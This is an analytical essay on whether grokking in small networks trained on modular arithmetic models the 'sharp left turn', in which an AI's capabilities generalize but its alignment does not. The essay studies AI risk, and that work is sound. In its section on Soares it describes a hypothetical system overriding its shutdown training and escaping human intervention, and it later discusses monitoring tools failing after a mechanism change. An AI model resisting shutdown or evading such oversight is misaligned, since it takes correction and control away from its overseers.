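# Grokking and the sharp left turn: generalizing within one task versus across domains

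## What grokking is and what the sharp left turn predicts

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on examples it has never seen only much later in the same training run. Researchers have studied it mostly in small networks on small mathematical tasks. The sharp left turn is a predicted event in far more powerful systems, in which an AI's abilities carry over to fields far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Alignment here means that the system pursues what its developers want. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, used the phrase for this event in 2022.

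Grokking and the sharp left turn both involve a jump in generalization, the ability of a trained system to handle cases outside its training. That is probably why people who write about AI risk sometimes use grokking to picture the sharp left turn, though usually only in a sentence or two. Soares does not mention grokking in his post, and the original grokking paper is about how small networks learn and makes no claim about AI risk. Whether grokking is a good model of what Soares predicts depends on the details of each.

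### Filling in a table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), all then at OpenAI, named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained networks on tables of binary operations, which take two items and return a third, as multiplication does. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit as hours do on a clock, so 96 + 3 modulo 97 is 2. Their most striking result is for division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For instance, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 times 2 is 98, which wraps around to 1.

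That table has 97 rows and 96 columns, because division by zero is undefined, which makes 9,312 cells. The researchers trained the network on a randomly chosen half of the cells and tested it on the other half, called the held-out examples. The network has to fill in these blanks, which Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku.

It is a harder puzzle than it sounds, because each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol. The input contains no digits, and nothing in it indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network can learn a symbol's meaning only from the equations in which the symbol appears. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task for the network, since relabeling the entries of one table gives the other.

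A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with roughly 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Training runs the network on examples, measures its error with a number called the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One update of all the weights is a step, and one pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right, and held-out accuracy is the share it gets right among examples it never trained on.

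In the division run, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy stayed around chance (about 1%, with 97 possible answers) and barely improved before 100,000 steps. Held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to approach 100%, roughly a thousand times as many as training accuracy. Anyone who stopped the run after 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorized half the table and learned nothing about division.

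Power and colleagues chose that run to show how long the delay can get, not to show the normal course of training. The delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network could generalize. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. They also measured how the delay depends on the amount of data, using a table that gives the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. When between 25% and 30% of the cells were available for training, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%.

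On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network failed to generalize within the allotted training steps even when it trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues concluded that it had simply memorized the training examples. So long training does not guarantee grokking, even on tasks this small.

### How large the unseen part is

In a later, simple experiment, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the remaining 8,940 or so. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

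A network that had only memorized its training pairs would get the other 8,940 right no more often than chance, which is below 1%. Getting almost all of them right requires a rule that works outside the training set, so the network has generalized. The unseen pairs outnumber the training pairs by more than two to one.

The generalization is also limited. With 30% of the table to train on, each number from 0 to 112 appears in the first position of about 34 training pairs and in the second position of about 34 more. Every test question is therefore a new pairing of two numbers the network has seen many times. We can call this held-out interpolation, meaning correct answers on unseen combinations of familiar inputs, for the one function the network trained on.

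### Weight decay and circuits

The long flat stretch is puzzling because the loss is close to zero once a network gets every training example right. A loss that small barely changes the weights, so something else has to move them.

The usual candidate explanation is weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In its textbook form it adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The optimizer that both groups used in most of their experiments instead shrinks the weights directly at each step.) The penalty keeps acting after the training error has vanished, so if a rule needs less total weight than a list of thousands of separate answers, weight decay will slowly favour the rule.

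A circuit is a set of weights in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Nanda and colleagues found a circuit for addition modulo 113 that represents numbers as rotations around a circle and adds them by combining the rotations. When they removed the components that do this, accuracy fell to chance. A circuit that computes answers by a rule is called a generalizing circuit, and one that stores the training answers one by one is called a memorizing circuit.

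A side experiment by Power and colleagues suggests that a network can have enough capacity to memorize exceptions and still learn the general pattern. They made some of the training equations wrong by swapping their answers. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, wrong answers included, and with up to about 1,000 such equations they generalized to the rest of the table almost as well as before.

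Researchers disagree about how necessary weight decay is for grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they trained without regularization, meaning methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting. But the million-step run on division used no weight decay. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) review the rival explanations in *A Survey on Grokking*. One is that instabilities late in training move the weights abruptly into a new region, which happens to have a similar effect to weight decay. They also report experiments in which networks grokked under a penalty that pushed their weights up. They conclude that several mechanisms may be at work at different stages, which seems fair.

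The evidence is better on what sets the length of the delay, at least for modular arithmetic. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained a simpler type of network in 384 configurations and fitted a formula to the time at which generalization begins. That time is inversely proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power 2.04, the strength of weight decay raised to the power 0.64, and the width of the network raised to the power 0.27. Doubling the data therefore cuts the time to about a quarter, doubling the weight decay cuts it to just under two thirds, and doubling the width cuts it by only about a sixth.

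The formula accounts for about 73% of the variation, so it is a rough guide. It also gives a much gentler slope than the earlier measurement on rearrangements. By Kataria's exponent, cutting the training data from 27% to 26% of the table should lengthen the wait by about 8%, whereas Power and colleagues found an increase of 40 to 50%. The tasks and networks differ, and a single formula fitted over a wide range may smooth out a steep rise near the minimum amount of data.

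### How far the word stretches

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and made it disappear on the algorithmic tasks where it was first observed. The delay in generalization can therefore occur on natural data, but it depends on training conditions that researchers can control.

People now sometimes apply the word "grokking" to any late or surprising improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines grokking by the large delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and explicitly warns against calling every late rise in a test curve grokking. The narrow definition is more useful here because many things could make an AI system improve suddenly. In this sense, grokking happens when a network that has already fitted its training data shows no progress on held-out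 examples for a long time, and then becomes accurate on them.

### What Soares predicts

The sharp left turn comes from a blog post, *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), and its evidence is very different from the evidence for grokking. Soares guesses that at some point a team will build a system that generalizes far enough outside its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. The system would probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats. He compares this to the moon landing, which humans achieved without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

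Soares predicts that when an AI system's capabilities leap, its alignment will fail to keep up. He argues this from human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for passing on their genes, and it produced creatures with hunger and a sex drive, which served that end well enough at the time. When humans later became able to reason about almost anything, including genetics, they still didn't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Their general competence carried over to new circumstances, but their alignment with what selection had optimized for did not.

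Soares argues that competence carries over so well because good capabilities form an "attractor well", a state that many different paths of development lead into. Training on very different problems teaches the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares this to arithmetic, where a few laws cover endless facts about apples and bags. A system that moves towards this structure gets better at many things, including things it has never practised. It need not move far, since humans are well ahead of chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills while still being far from perfect reasoners.

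The well does not determine what the competent system is trying to achieve, and nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers had in mind. Soares also expects the slide to undo earlier safety work. If developers have trained a system to let people shut it down, that training amounts to a habit, and a system that has become good at pursuing goals will have reasons to override it, since the system can achieve very little once shut down. He illustrates this with a fictional laboratory that trains its systems in video games and simulations, finds them easy to direct and willing to be switched off, and decides that alignment was not so hard, although all of its evidence comes from before the turn.

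In a follow-up that July, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) wrote that the turn happens when a system slides into the capabilities well and its alignment does not generalize as well as its capabilities. In his view, this slide seems likely to break alignment properties that held before.

Soares's sharp left turn involves intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He says that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself in ever faster cycles, is one way for the turn to happen, but he does not mean it in particular.

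Soares says he is summarizing a position, not proving it. The post contains no experiment, and its main support for a sudden gain in capability is a single historical case, that of humans pulling away from other animals. Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, reviews the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and describes Quintin Pope's objection to this argument. Pope argues that humans pulled away because they could pass ideas to one another at a far higher rate. Language models already take in human ideas at a similar rate, so he expects no comparable jump for them.

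Byrnes thinks this account is incomplete, because passing ideas on is only useful if someone can also tell good ideas from bad ones and keep building on the good ones. He argues that this combination works in any field. The scientific method, for example, served seventeenth-century physics and now serves biotechnology. This is a more concrete version of Soares's well, since it describes a procedure that would let a system work in fields it has no training in. Byrnes does not base his argument on evolution, which he considers a poor analogy for training an AI.

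Soares admits that the prediction is also hard to test in advance. Language models answer moral questions about as well as other questions, but this does not reassure him, because he expects systems to do well on such measures before the turn. He names a few things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence or seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn. He does not say which thresholds, but expects to recognize them when he sees them.

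### The claims, separated

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022), published two months after Soares first set out the idea, splits it into claims that people can accept or reject separately. A domain in these claims is a field of tasks with its own facts and methods, such as biology or cyberattack.

- Claim 1: an AI system's capabilities generalize to many domains. The system achieves impressive things, and it also performs well in new domains that its training did not optimize for, with no tuning for them.
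- Claim 1a, optional: capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b, optional: they generalize in a discrete phase transition, and not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before fail during this transition.
- Claim 3: humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it, because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem fast enough.

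In this setting, a phase transition is a change in behaviour that is very rapid compared with the training before and after it. The capability side of the sharp left turn consists of Claims 1, 1a and 1b. Claims 2 and 3 are about alignment and people, and grokking experiments have no obvious bearing on them, since a network that adds numbers has no aims for its developers to get wrong.

Krakovna and colleagues make Claim 1 the foundation because nobody is going to train an AI for the task of disempowering humanity. If a system ever becomes good at that, the ability will have to come from competence that it acquired for other purposes and that turned out to apply more widely. The two optional claims make the scenario worse, because a sudden change across all domains at once would leave less time to react, but the scenario is a threat without them. In a later note on the post, one of the four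 writers compared the sharp left turn with a more widely held account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The writer found that the wider account requires capabilities to generalize far and humans to fail to intervene, but does not require the generalization to be simultaneous or discontinuous.

Soares's text is less specific about speed than its title suggests. He writes that capabilities leap and improvement happens quickly, but his main example is the arrival of humans, which was fast only by evolutionary standards. A reader could accept most of his argument and still think that competence will spread from field to field over several years.

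### Where grokking comes in

Grokking resembles only claim 1b. A measure of performance stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, with no change in the data or the training method at the time of the rise. The division table result is evidence that neural networks can acquire an ability abruptly, late in training and with little warning from the usual test scores.

A reader who reviewed Soares's post directly connects it to grokking in a comment titled *Sharp Left Turn*. The reader first describes a gradual route, in which a network starts as a loose collection of heuristics and the more goal-directed ones slowly come to dominate. The reader then suggests that the transition could instead be "more akin to grokking", with the network switching at some point from the loose collection to a single coherent agent that training had been pointing towards all along. The reader adds that they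 have not worked on the problem and do not understand it well.

The remark describes what happens inside the network but doesn't address where the result would work. Nanda's network can only give one of 113 answers, and after it groks, it gives the right one for nearly every pair of numbers in its table. Soares's system would do well at bioengineering without having trained for it. Grokking might resemble the sharp left turn only in the shape of the curve, in which case it is relevant only to how fast an ability can appear. The resemblance might go deeper if replacing many narrow tricks with one compact method is also what would let a larger system work in fields it never trained on. Grokking looks a good deal like Claim 1b, but it is unclear whether it bears on Claim 1.

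## The case that grokking shows the wrong kind of generalization

Claim 1 describes a system that performs well in new domains "which were not optimized for during training", while a grokked network performs well on the rest of the table it trained on. The obvious objection to using grokking as a model of the sharp left turn is that these abilities have little in common, even if both appear suddenly. Nobody seems to have argued this at length, so anyone who wants the strongest version has to build it from research on grokking and from what people who expect a sharp left turn have written about its causes. One part of the objection is about how far the new ability extends, and the other is about what does the learning.

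### Why a grokked network cannot leave its table

Researchers usually test a grokked network on the table its training examples came from, but in the standard experiments, testing it more widely would not reveal broader generalization. Each number is an arbitrary symbol that the network stores as a vector of weights, and training examples shape that vector only when they contain the symbol.

Suppose a network is trained on addition modulo 97, with every equation containing 42 or 58 removed from the training data. Swapping the names of those two numbers leaves the training data, and therefore the training, unchanged, but it changes the correct answer to 42 + 1 from 43 to 59. Whatever the network answers is wrong under at least one of the two namings, and its training gives it no basis for choosing between them.

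Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a general version of this symmetry for a two-layer network that learns modular addition from random starting weights. Renaming all the first numbers, all the second numbers and all the answers, each in a different way, doesn't change how the network trains. They add that the result is not specific to their architecture, and that something similar holds for Adam, an optimizer common in grokking experiments.

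They don't discuss missing numbers, but a limit follows directly. If ten numbers never appear in first position during training, the network's answers to "missing number plus 7" have the same distribution for all ten. The correct answers are all different, so on average the network gets at most one in ten right. This holds even if the ten numbers appear often in second position.

If only one number is missing, a person could fill in its row by elimination, because every answer occurs exactly once in each column of an addition table. But the network's vector for that number is still at its random starting values, apart from any shrinkage from weight decay, so there is no reason to expect the network to answer well.

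Relabeling also helps to explain why grokking works. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies tables in which every symbol occurs once in each row and once in each column, such as the table for addition modulo 97. The researchers made ten scrambled versions of that table by randomly relabeling its rows, columns and answers. As a formula, x + y has two terms, while a scrambled version has about 9,100 and looks like noise. Even so, in all 30 runs the networks memorized the training cells and then generalized, with a median held-out accuracy of 100%.

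They also trained networks on Latin squares that they had assembled at random. All 24 of those runs fitted the training cells and ended below 0.14% on the held-out ones, when guessing would give about 1%. (A network can do worse than guessing here by reusing symbols it has already seen in the same row or column, which is always wrong.)

Gu and colleagues prove that any learner that sees only some of the cells of a large random Latin square will almost certainly fail to fill in the rest. The proof is a counting argument. A learner gives one completed table for each set of observations, and there are so many more Latin squares than sets of observations that it can be close to right on only a tiny share of the squares. For a table the size of the one in the addition experiment described earlier (113 symbols, 30% of the cells visible), their formula gives a less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ chance of reaching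 99% accuracy.

So the grokked network succeeds because the visible cells of an addition table, combined with a preference for small weights, nearly determine the hidden ones. Gu and colleagues prove that, for addition and a family of similar operations, every network that fits the visible cells with the least possible total weight gets almost all the hidden cells right once the table is big enough. This is an idealized picture of where weight decay leads, and they don't claim that real training runs get there exactly.

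One of their side experiments suggests that the networks generalize only as far as the data is regular. The experiment used a 64-symbol table that combined a regular two-symbol table with a random 32-symbol one. On held-out cells, the trained networks identified which half of the symbols contained the answer with more than 98% accuracy, but their accuracy on the exact answer was at chance or below.

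The same paper also has some evidence for the other side. The share of an addition table that a network must be trained on falls as the table grows, from 33% with 47 numbers to 20% with 211. At 20%, the network works out four cells for every one it was trained on. That is a lot of generalization by one measure, but all of those cells are in the same table.

Some grokking experiments don't use arbitrary symbols. In the image, language and molecule tasks of Liu and colleagues, new inputs resemble old ones and there is no finite table to complete. The relabeling argument doesn't apply to these cases, at least in this form. The critic can still point out that the held-out images belong to the same task as the training images, so an experiment that stops at grokking doesn't test generalization to any other task.

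### Three things that "interpolation" can mean

Critics often say that neural networks only interpolate, and a critic of the grokking analogy will want to say the same. A defender might reply that a grokked network extrapolates, because held-out cells lie outside the training data. Whether either is right depends on which of three meanings of "interpolate" and "extrapolate" they have in mind.

In one usage, a model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly, with a training loss of zero. Exact fitting doesn't distinguish a grokked network from one that has only memorized, because both do it.

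Interpolation and extrapolation can be defined geometrically, by treating each input as a point in space. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as corners. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates on a new input if the input lies in this hull, and extrapolates if it lies outside. They warn against confusing this sense of interpolation with fitting the training data exactly.

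By the geometric definition, a network that learns modular addition never interpolates on a held-out pair. This follows from how the inputs are encoded. Mohamadi and colleagues encode a number a as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. The input for a pair (a, b) is the vector for a followed by the vector for b.

1. Suppose a held-out pair (a, b) were a weighted average of training pairs, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1.
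2. In the held-out pair, the entry for a in the first half is 1. In the average, that entry is the total weight of the training pairs whose first number is a.
3. That total can be 1 only if every training pair with any weight has a as its first number.
4. The same reasoning on the second half shows that every training pair with any weight has b as its second number.
5. So the only pair that can carry weight is (a, b) itself, which is not in the training set.

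Even if a network trains on all but one cell of a 113 × 113 table, the last cell is outside the convex hull of the other 12,768. A defender can therefore truthfully say that grokked networks extrapolate, but in this sense a network that memorizes the rest of the table and guesses the last cell correctly also extrapolates.

In ordinary high-dimensional data, too, new points usually fall outside the convex hull of the training points. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues find that test images almost always lie outside the hull of the training images once they consider enough dimensions. They conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to generalization, since models do very well on such images.

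Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that they looked in the wrong space. He compressed the last hidden layer of networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, reducing its 128 numbers to as few as he could without losing accuracy. Four to eight were enough, and in that compressed space most test images fell inside the hull. Nearness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did.

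His objection matters for grokking because whether a held-out pair lies inside the hull changes partway through the network. While the circuit for modular addition still holds the two numbers as separate points on a circle, the proof above carries over and a held-out pair is outside the hull, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. Once the circuit has combined the two rotations, only the sum matters. A held-out pair then lands on the same point as every training pair with the same sum, of which there are about 34 when 30% of a 113 × 113 table is used for training, so it is trivially inside the hull. This is a deduction about an idealized circuit, and measurements on a real network would be messier.

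The remaining sense is held-out interpolation, which concerns unseen combinations of familiar inputs. It fits the experiments whichever layer one examines. The critic's argument needs this sense because a network can be unable to answer any question outside its table even if every test question lies outside the convex hull of the training points.

### Five levels of generalization

Researchers have tested grokked networks and language models on many kinds of generalization between filling in a missing table cell and learning a new science, so "narrow" and "broad" are too coarse to describe the evidence. Five levels cover the range.

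| Level | What is new at test time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unseen inputs of the trained function | Adding two numbers whose pairing training left out |
| 2 | Items that training never used with the rule | Chaining two facts that the network learned only separately, after it learned to chain others |
| 3 | A new function of the same family | Moving from modular addition to modular subtraction |
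| 4 | A problem that needs learned skills combined, or a different method | An equation that needs both addition and multiplication, after learning each alone |
| 5 | A new domain, with no tuning for it | Good work in biology from a system whose developers trained it for software |

At levels 3 and 4, it matters whether the system gets any training on the new problem. Learning a second function faster because of the first is a benefit, but a smaller one than solving the second with no training on it. Level 5 rules out such help from developers but allows the system to work out the new domain for itself.

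Grokking is by definition a level 1 phenomenon, while Claim 1 is about level 5. A model can improve at level 1 and still fail completely at every other level.

The levels are finer than the best-known published scale, which comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), an essay on how to test AI systems. It distinguishes local, broad and extreme generalization. Local generalization means handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of examples. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, such as making coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Level 1 is local generalization, and level 5 is close to extreme generalization. Levels 2 to 4 fall between them, where most of the useful experiments are.

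The same essay distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. A held-out cell is new only to the network, because the experimenter can compute the whole table and knows the right answers in advance. Claim 1 is alarming largely because the developers would not have that knowledge when the system did things that nobody had trained it to do or checked.

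The essay also offers an explanation of why grokking looks so impressive. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a good deal about their general ability, because they must have used it to learn the game. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired the skill another way. Something similar probably happens with modular division. A person who worked out the rule from half a table of meaningless symbols would very likely be good at other puzzles, and it is easy to assume the same of a network that has learned nothing else.

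Some tests of rule learning go further but stay within one task. In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) train networks on classic algorithms and test them on longer inputs or on numbers larger than any in training. In one case, the training lists had 8 numbers and the test lists had up to 1,024. They regard success on unseen magnitudes as the clearest evidence that a model has learned a rule rather than a lookup table. Such a result would count as level 2 here. The standard grokking task can't be tested this way, because addition modulo 113 uses only 113 numbers and the network sees them as arbitrary symbols with no size. Researchers therefore have to look inside a grokked network to find out that it follows a rule, whereas correct answers on larger numbers can show that a network follows one.

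### What does the learning

Even if a defender finds a grokked network that reaches level 3 or 4, the critic can still object that the improvement comes from the wrong source.

Krakovna and colleagues expect capabilities to generalize far if the system does its learning and reasoning outside the training process. They compare this to human culture, which builds up outside genetic evolution and changes much faster. An AI might search through possibilities internally, hand parts of a problem to other agents, write notes to itself, or gain a memory that lets its knowledge grow past some critical point. None of these requires the weights to change when the system becomes more capable.

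Their explanation of why the gain might be sudden is similar. They imagine a system whose many skills improve steadily but are all held back by one missing piece. When some input supplies that piece, the system's existing abilities become far more effective. They compare this to a language model that does much better once its prompt contains a few worked examples. Grokking is sudden in a different way, because the jump in test performance comes from thousands of further weight updates on the same data.

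So the critic can challenge even the resemblance to Claim 1b. A curve rises steeply in both cases, but in grokking the optimizer has had to build a new ability, while in the scenario of Krakovna and colleagues the ability was largely there already and the situation changed. They do list one possibility in which training itself finds a general learning algorithm that replaces narrower heuristics, and a defender of the analogy would naturally start there.

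Byrnes offers a sharper test in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, from January 2025. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new training data. Humans as a species have done the same on a larger scale, going from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with basically the same brains. He calls this open-ended autonomous learning. In a reply to a commenter, he defines the sharp left turn as the transition from AI systems that can't do it to systems that can.

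He didn't think the AI models available when he wrote had this ability to any significant degree. People improved them by adding layers, new data and new training methods. A model could build on its own ideas within a context window, the text it can take in at once, but it couldn't correct its permanent knowledge as a person does on realizing that a belief makes no sense.

Grokking does not fail this test simply because an optimizer does the improving. One of Byrnes's own examples of autonomous learning is AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself, and its weights also improve through training. By that standard, a grokking network looks like a candidate, since it too keeps improving with no new data. The division run used the same 4,656 equations for a million steps, and in that respect it resembles the mathematicians in their building.

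Unlike AlphaZero and the mathematicians, a grokking network generates nothing during training. AlphaZero generates its own games, and a chess simulator determines who won. The mathematicians generate their own ideas and judge for themselves whether those ideas are coherent. In grokking, the experimenter fixes the questions and supplies the answers, and the optimizer adjusts the weights until the errors and the total weight are both small. Once held-out accuracy reaches 100%, the network has nothing more to learn from the task. Mathematicians who finished one table would move on to another problem, and Byrnes argues that they could keep doing this indefinitely.

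After training stops, the network's weights are fixed, so answering more addition questions does not make it better at anything.

Mohamadi and colleagues explain the delay in a way that fits this picture well. Early in training, their network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with the training examples under a fixed measure of similarity. Because the training process treats every relabeled table alike, no such fixed measure can favour addition in advance. They prove that a kernel method with this symmetry will have a large squared error unless it trains on a constant fraction of all possible pairs, though they leave open whether it must also pick the wrong answers.

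A weak penalty on the weights later pushes the network out of this phase and into one where it builds internal features that suit the task. They prove that the solutions favoured in this second phase need only about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, a fraction that shrinks as p grows. In their experiments, starting from much smaller weights removed the gap between the training and test curves. On this account, the optimizer's effect on the weights and their starting values explain the whole sequence, including the delay, without the network contributing to its own improvement.

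Byrnes's view of how fast the transition would happen also gives the analogy little support. He thinks it might look like one new training run with a better learning method, but he would bet on something more gradual, perhaps over a couple of years. He also doesn't see how scaling up the training methods popular at the time would produce it on its own. Grokking happens within a single run, with no change in method.

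### What a defender has to answer

The reach argument shows that modular arithmetic is not evidence for Claim 1, but it doesn't show that Claim 1 is false, or that a similar transition in a larger system would stay at level 1. A network that can only take in 113 symbols and give 113 answers could not show competence in biology even if grokking were the process that produces broad competence in larger systems. The experiments can't test for wider reach because the researchers deliberately kept them small.

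The defender therefore has to find the missing evidence in systems that could show it. Existing experiments that bear on levels 2 to 4 test whether a grokked rule applies to facts that training never combined, and whether a network that grokked one function has an advantage on others. But if the network improves on a second function only because the two functions share a component, such as the circular representation of numbers, the result supports generalization within a family of tasks and doesn't explain the step to a new domain.

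The defender also needs a reason why the step from level 1 to level 5 should be a matter of scale. Soares's candidate is a simple structure that he thinks underlies good thinking in every field. If that structure exists, a large network trained on many tasks might learn to use it, as a small one learns to use rotations for addition. But modular arithmetic has a rule that covers every cell, and the random Latin squares show what happens without one. Soares and his critics disagree about whether physics, bioengineering and psychology share such a rule, and no experiment on a single table can settle that.

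The defender has a better reply about the source of the learning. Ordinary training could produce a neural network that learns by itself, and grokking might model how that learner arises, though not what it does afterwards. This position is coherent but considerably weaker than the claim that grokking is a small sharp left turn. It also needs evidence that training can produce a general learner late and abruptly, after a long period in which the system relied on narrower methods.

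A defender who can't supply any of this can still say that neural networks sometimes acquire an ability abruptly. That is weaker than even Claim 1b, which says that capabilities generalize far in a phase transition. Grokking on a single table doesn't show capabilities generalizing far.

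## The case that the change of internal mechanism is what matters

A defender of the analogy can accept that a grokked network generalizes only within its own table and still think the important feature is the change in its internal mechanism. On the division table, the network got nearly all its training equations right from early in the run until the end. The way it produced those answers must have changed during that time, because by the end it also got the other half of the table right. Accuracy on the training equations alone would not have revealed the change.

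In both grokking and the sharp left turn, the defender argues, developers test a system on familiar situations and see steady behaviour while a different and more capable process takes over producing it. On this view, how broadly the new process generalizes in a toy network is a side issue. No source seems to defend the whole position, but several contain large parts of it, and one forum post tries to argue all the way from grokking to a dangerous AI.

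### What a laboratory model has to share

Biologists learned a lot about heredity from fruit flies because flies pass on genes in much the same way as people do, and their other differences from people don't matter for that purpose. Eric Michaud, who worked on the grokking experiments with images and language, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the grokking setup is "like a good model organism" for studying many aspects of deep learning. He was talking about how networks learn, not about AI risk, so it is the defender of this case who extends the comparison to the sharp left turn.

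In both grokking and the sharp left turn, ordinary training would have to move a network from one way of computing its answers to another, with no change in the data. The two ways agree on every training example and disagree on many other inputs. This is the feature that the laboratory model has to share, and it isn't specific to addition. A small network is the right place to study it because Nanda and colleagues could work out the whole algorithm that theirs had learned. A small network's inability to do biology doesn't make it a worse model of this change.

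I think this is a good reply to the complaint about size, but it is incomplete. Biologists trust flies on heredity because they have found the same machinery in human cells. They wouldn't use flies to study grammar. Similarly, someone has to check that the change of mechanism also happens in larger systems before small ones can stand in for them.

### Where a new mechanism enters the sharp left turn

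Krakovna and colleagues' account of Claim 2 gives this case some support. Claim 2 says that alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition, and Krakovna and colleagues write that this can happen because the new version of the system "gets its capability through something new". Suppose developers have learned to recognize a system's plans from certain patterns of activity inside it. If a later version makes its plans with different weights, those patterns may be absent while it plans. Grokking has some bearing on Claim 2, although a network that adds numbers has no aims. A tool for reading the network's stored answers would also stop being useful once the network computed them instead.

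They add that the techniques could also fail because the system reaches a qualitatively higher level of capability by scaling up the mechanisms it already had. A change of mechanism is therefore only one way Claim 2 could be true, and someone can expect a sharp left turn without expecting a change of mechanism.

The defender can also draw support from the list of ways in which capabilities could generalize far. One is that training might find a general meta-learning algorithm, a procedure for learning new things that the system acquires through training. This algorithm would replace the system's domain-specific heuristics, or rules of thumb, and greatly increase its rate of learning.

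A system might have one set of tricks for chess, another for tax law and another for chemistry, each taking up weights. A procedure that could work out the regularities of a field from the material in front of it might replace all three sets with less total weight, just as a rule for addition needs less weight than thousands of stored sums. The system's performance in the three fields need not change when the procedure takes over. But the system could then use the procedure on a fourth field at once, where the old tricks would have been no help.

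A learning procedure replacing a model's heuristics is the best candidate for a grokking-like event that leads to a sharp left turn, because a learning procedure, unlike a circuit for addition, is by nature useful on new problems. However, Krakovna and colleagues offer it only as a way for capabilities to generalize far. They explain a rapid transition differently, by proposing that existing skills all depend on one missing piece. Defenders of the mechanism argument have to take from grokking the idea that the replacement would be abrupt.

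### From grokking to a planner

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (orthonormal, 6 December 2022), a pseudonymous post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, argues for a similar event in more detail. The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where it means a learned model that is itself an optimizer. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that lower the loss. A trained network could be one too, roughly a "planner", if it works by searching through possible actions for those that best serve some goal.

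Orthonormal's argument starts from a common explanation of grokking, in which a network memorizes first because it can store answers with one small change at a time, whereas a rule is useful only once several parts work together. When further memorizing improves performance little, weight decay favours simple circuits that cover many cases, and these take over. Orthonormal then imagines a system that learns from rewards for its actions and keeps training after it has memorized an excellent policy (a choice of what to do in every situation) for a complicated but regular environment.

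The argument depends on Orthonormal's condition that, for some set of situations, the memorized policy is more complex than the planner plus whatever is needed to pick out those situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing the right action for one situation takes 1 unit of weight, the planner takes 3,000, and a circuit that recognizes when to rely on the planner takes 500. If the planner and the policy agree in 2,000 situations, using the planner for them replaces 2,000 units with 3,500, so weight decay favours the memorized policy. If they agree in 10,000, using the planner for them saves 6,500 units without changing any action.

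The same arithmetic shows how a simple planner displacing a complicated list is compatible with a claim by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Nanda's co-authors on the addition study. He proposes in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (Steinhardt, 2023) that simpler heuristics tend to give way to more complex ones as models grow and train on more data. The planner is more complex than any one stored action but simpler than 10,000 of them, so both writers can expect it to displace the list once the system has enough situations to cover.

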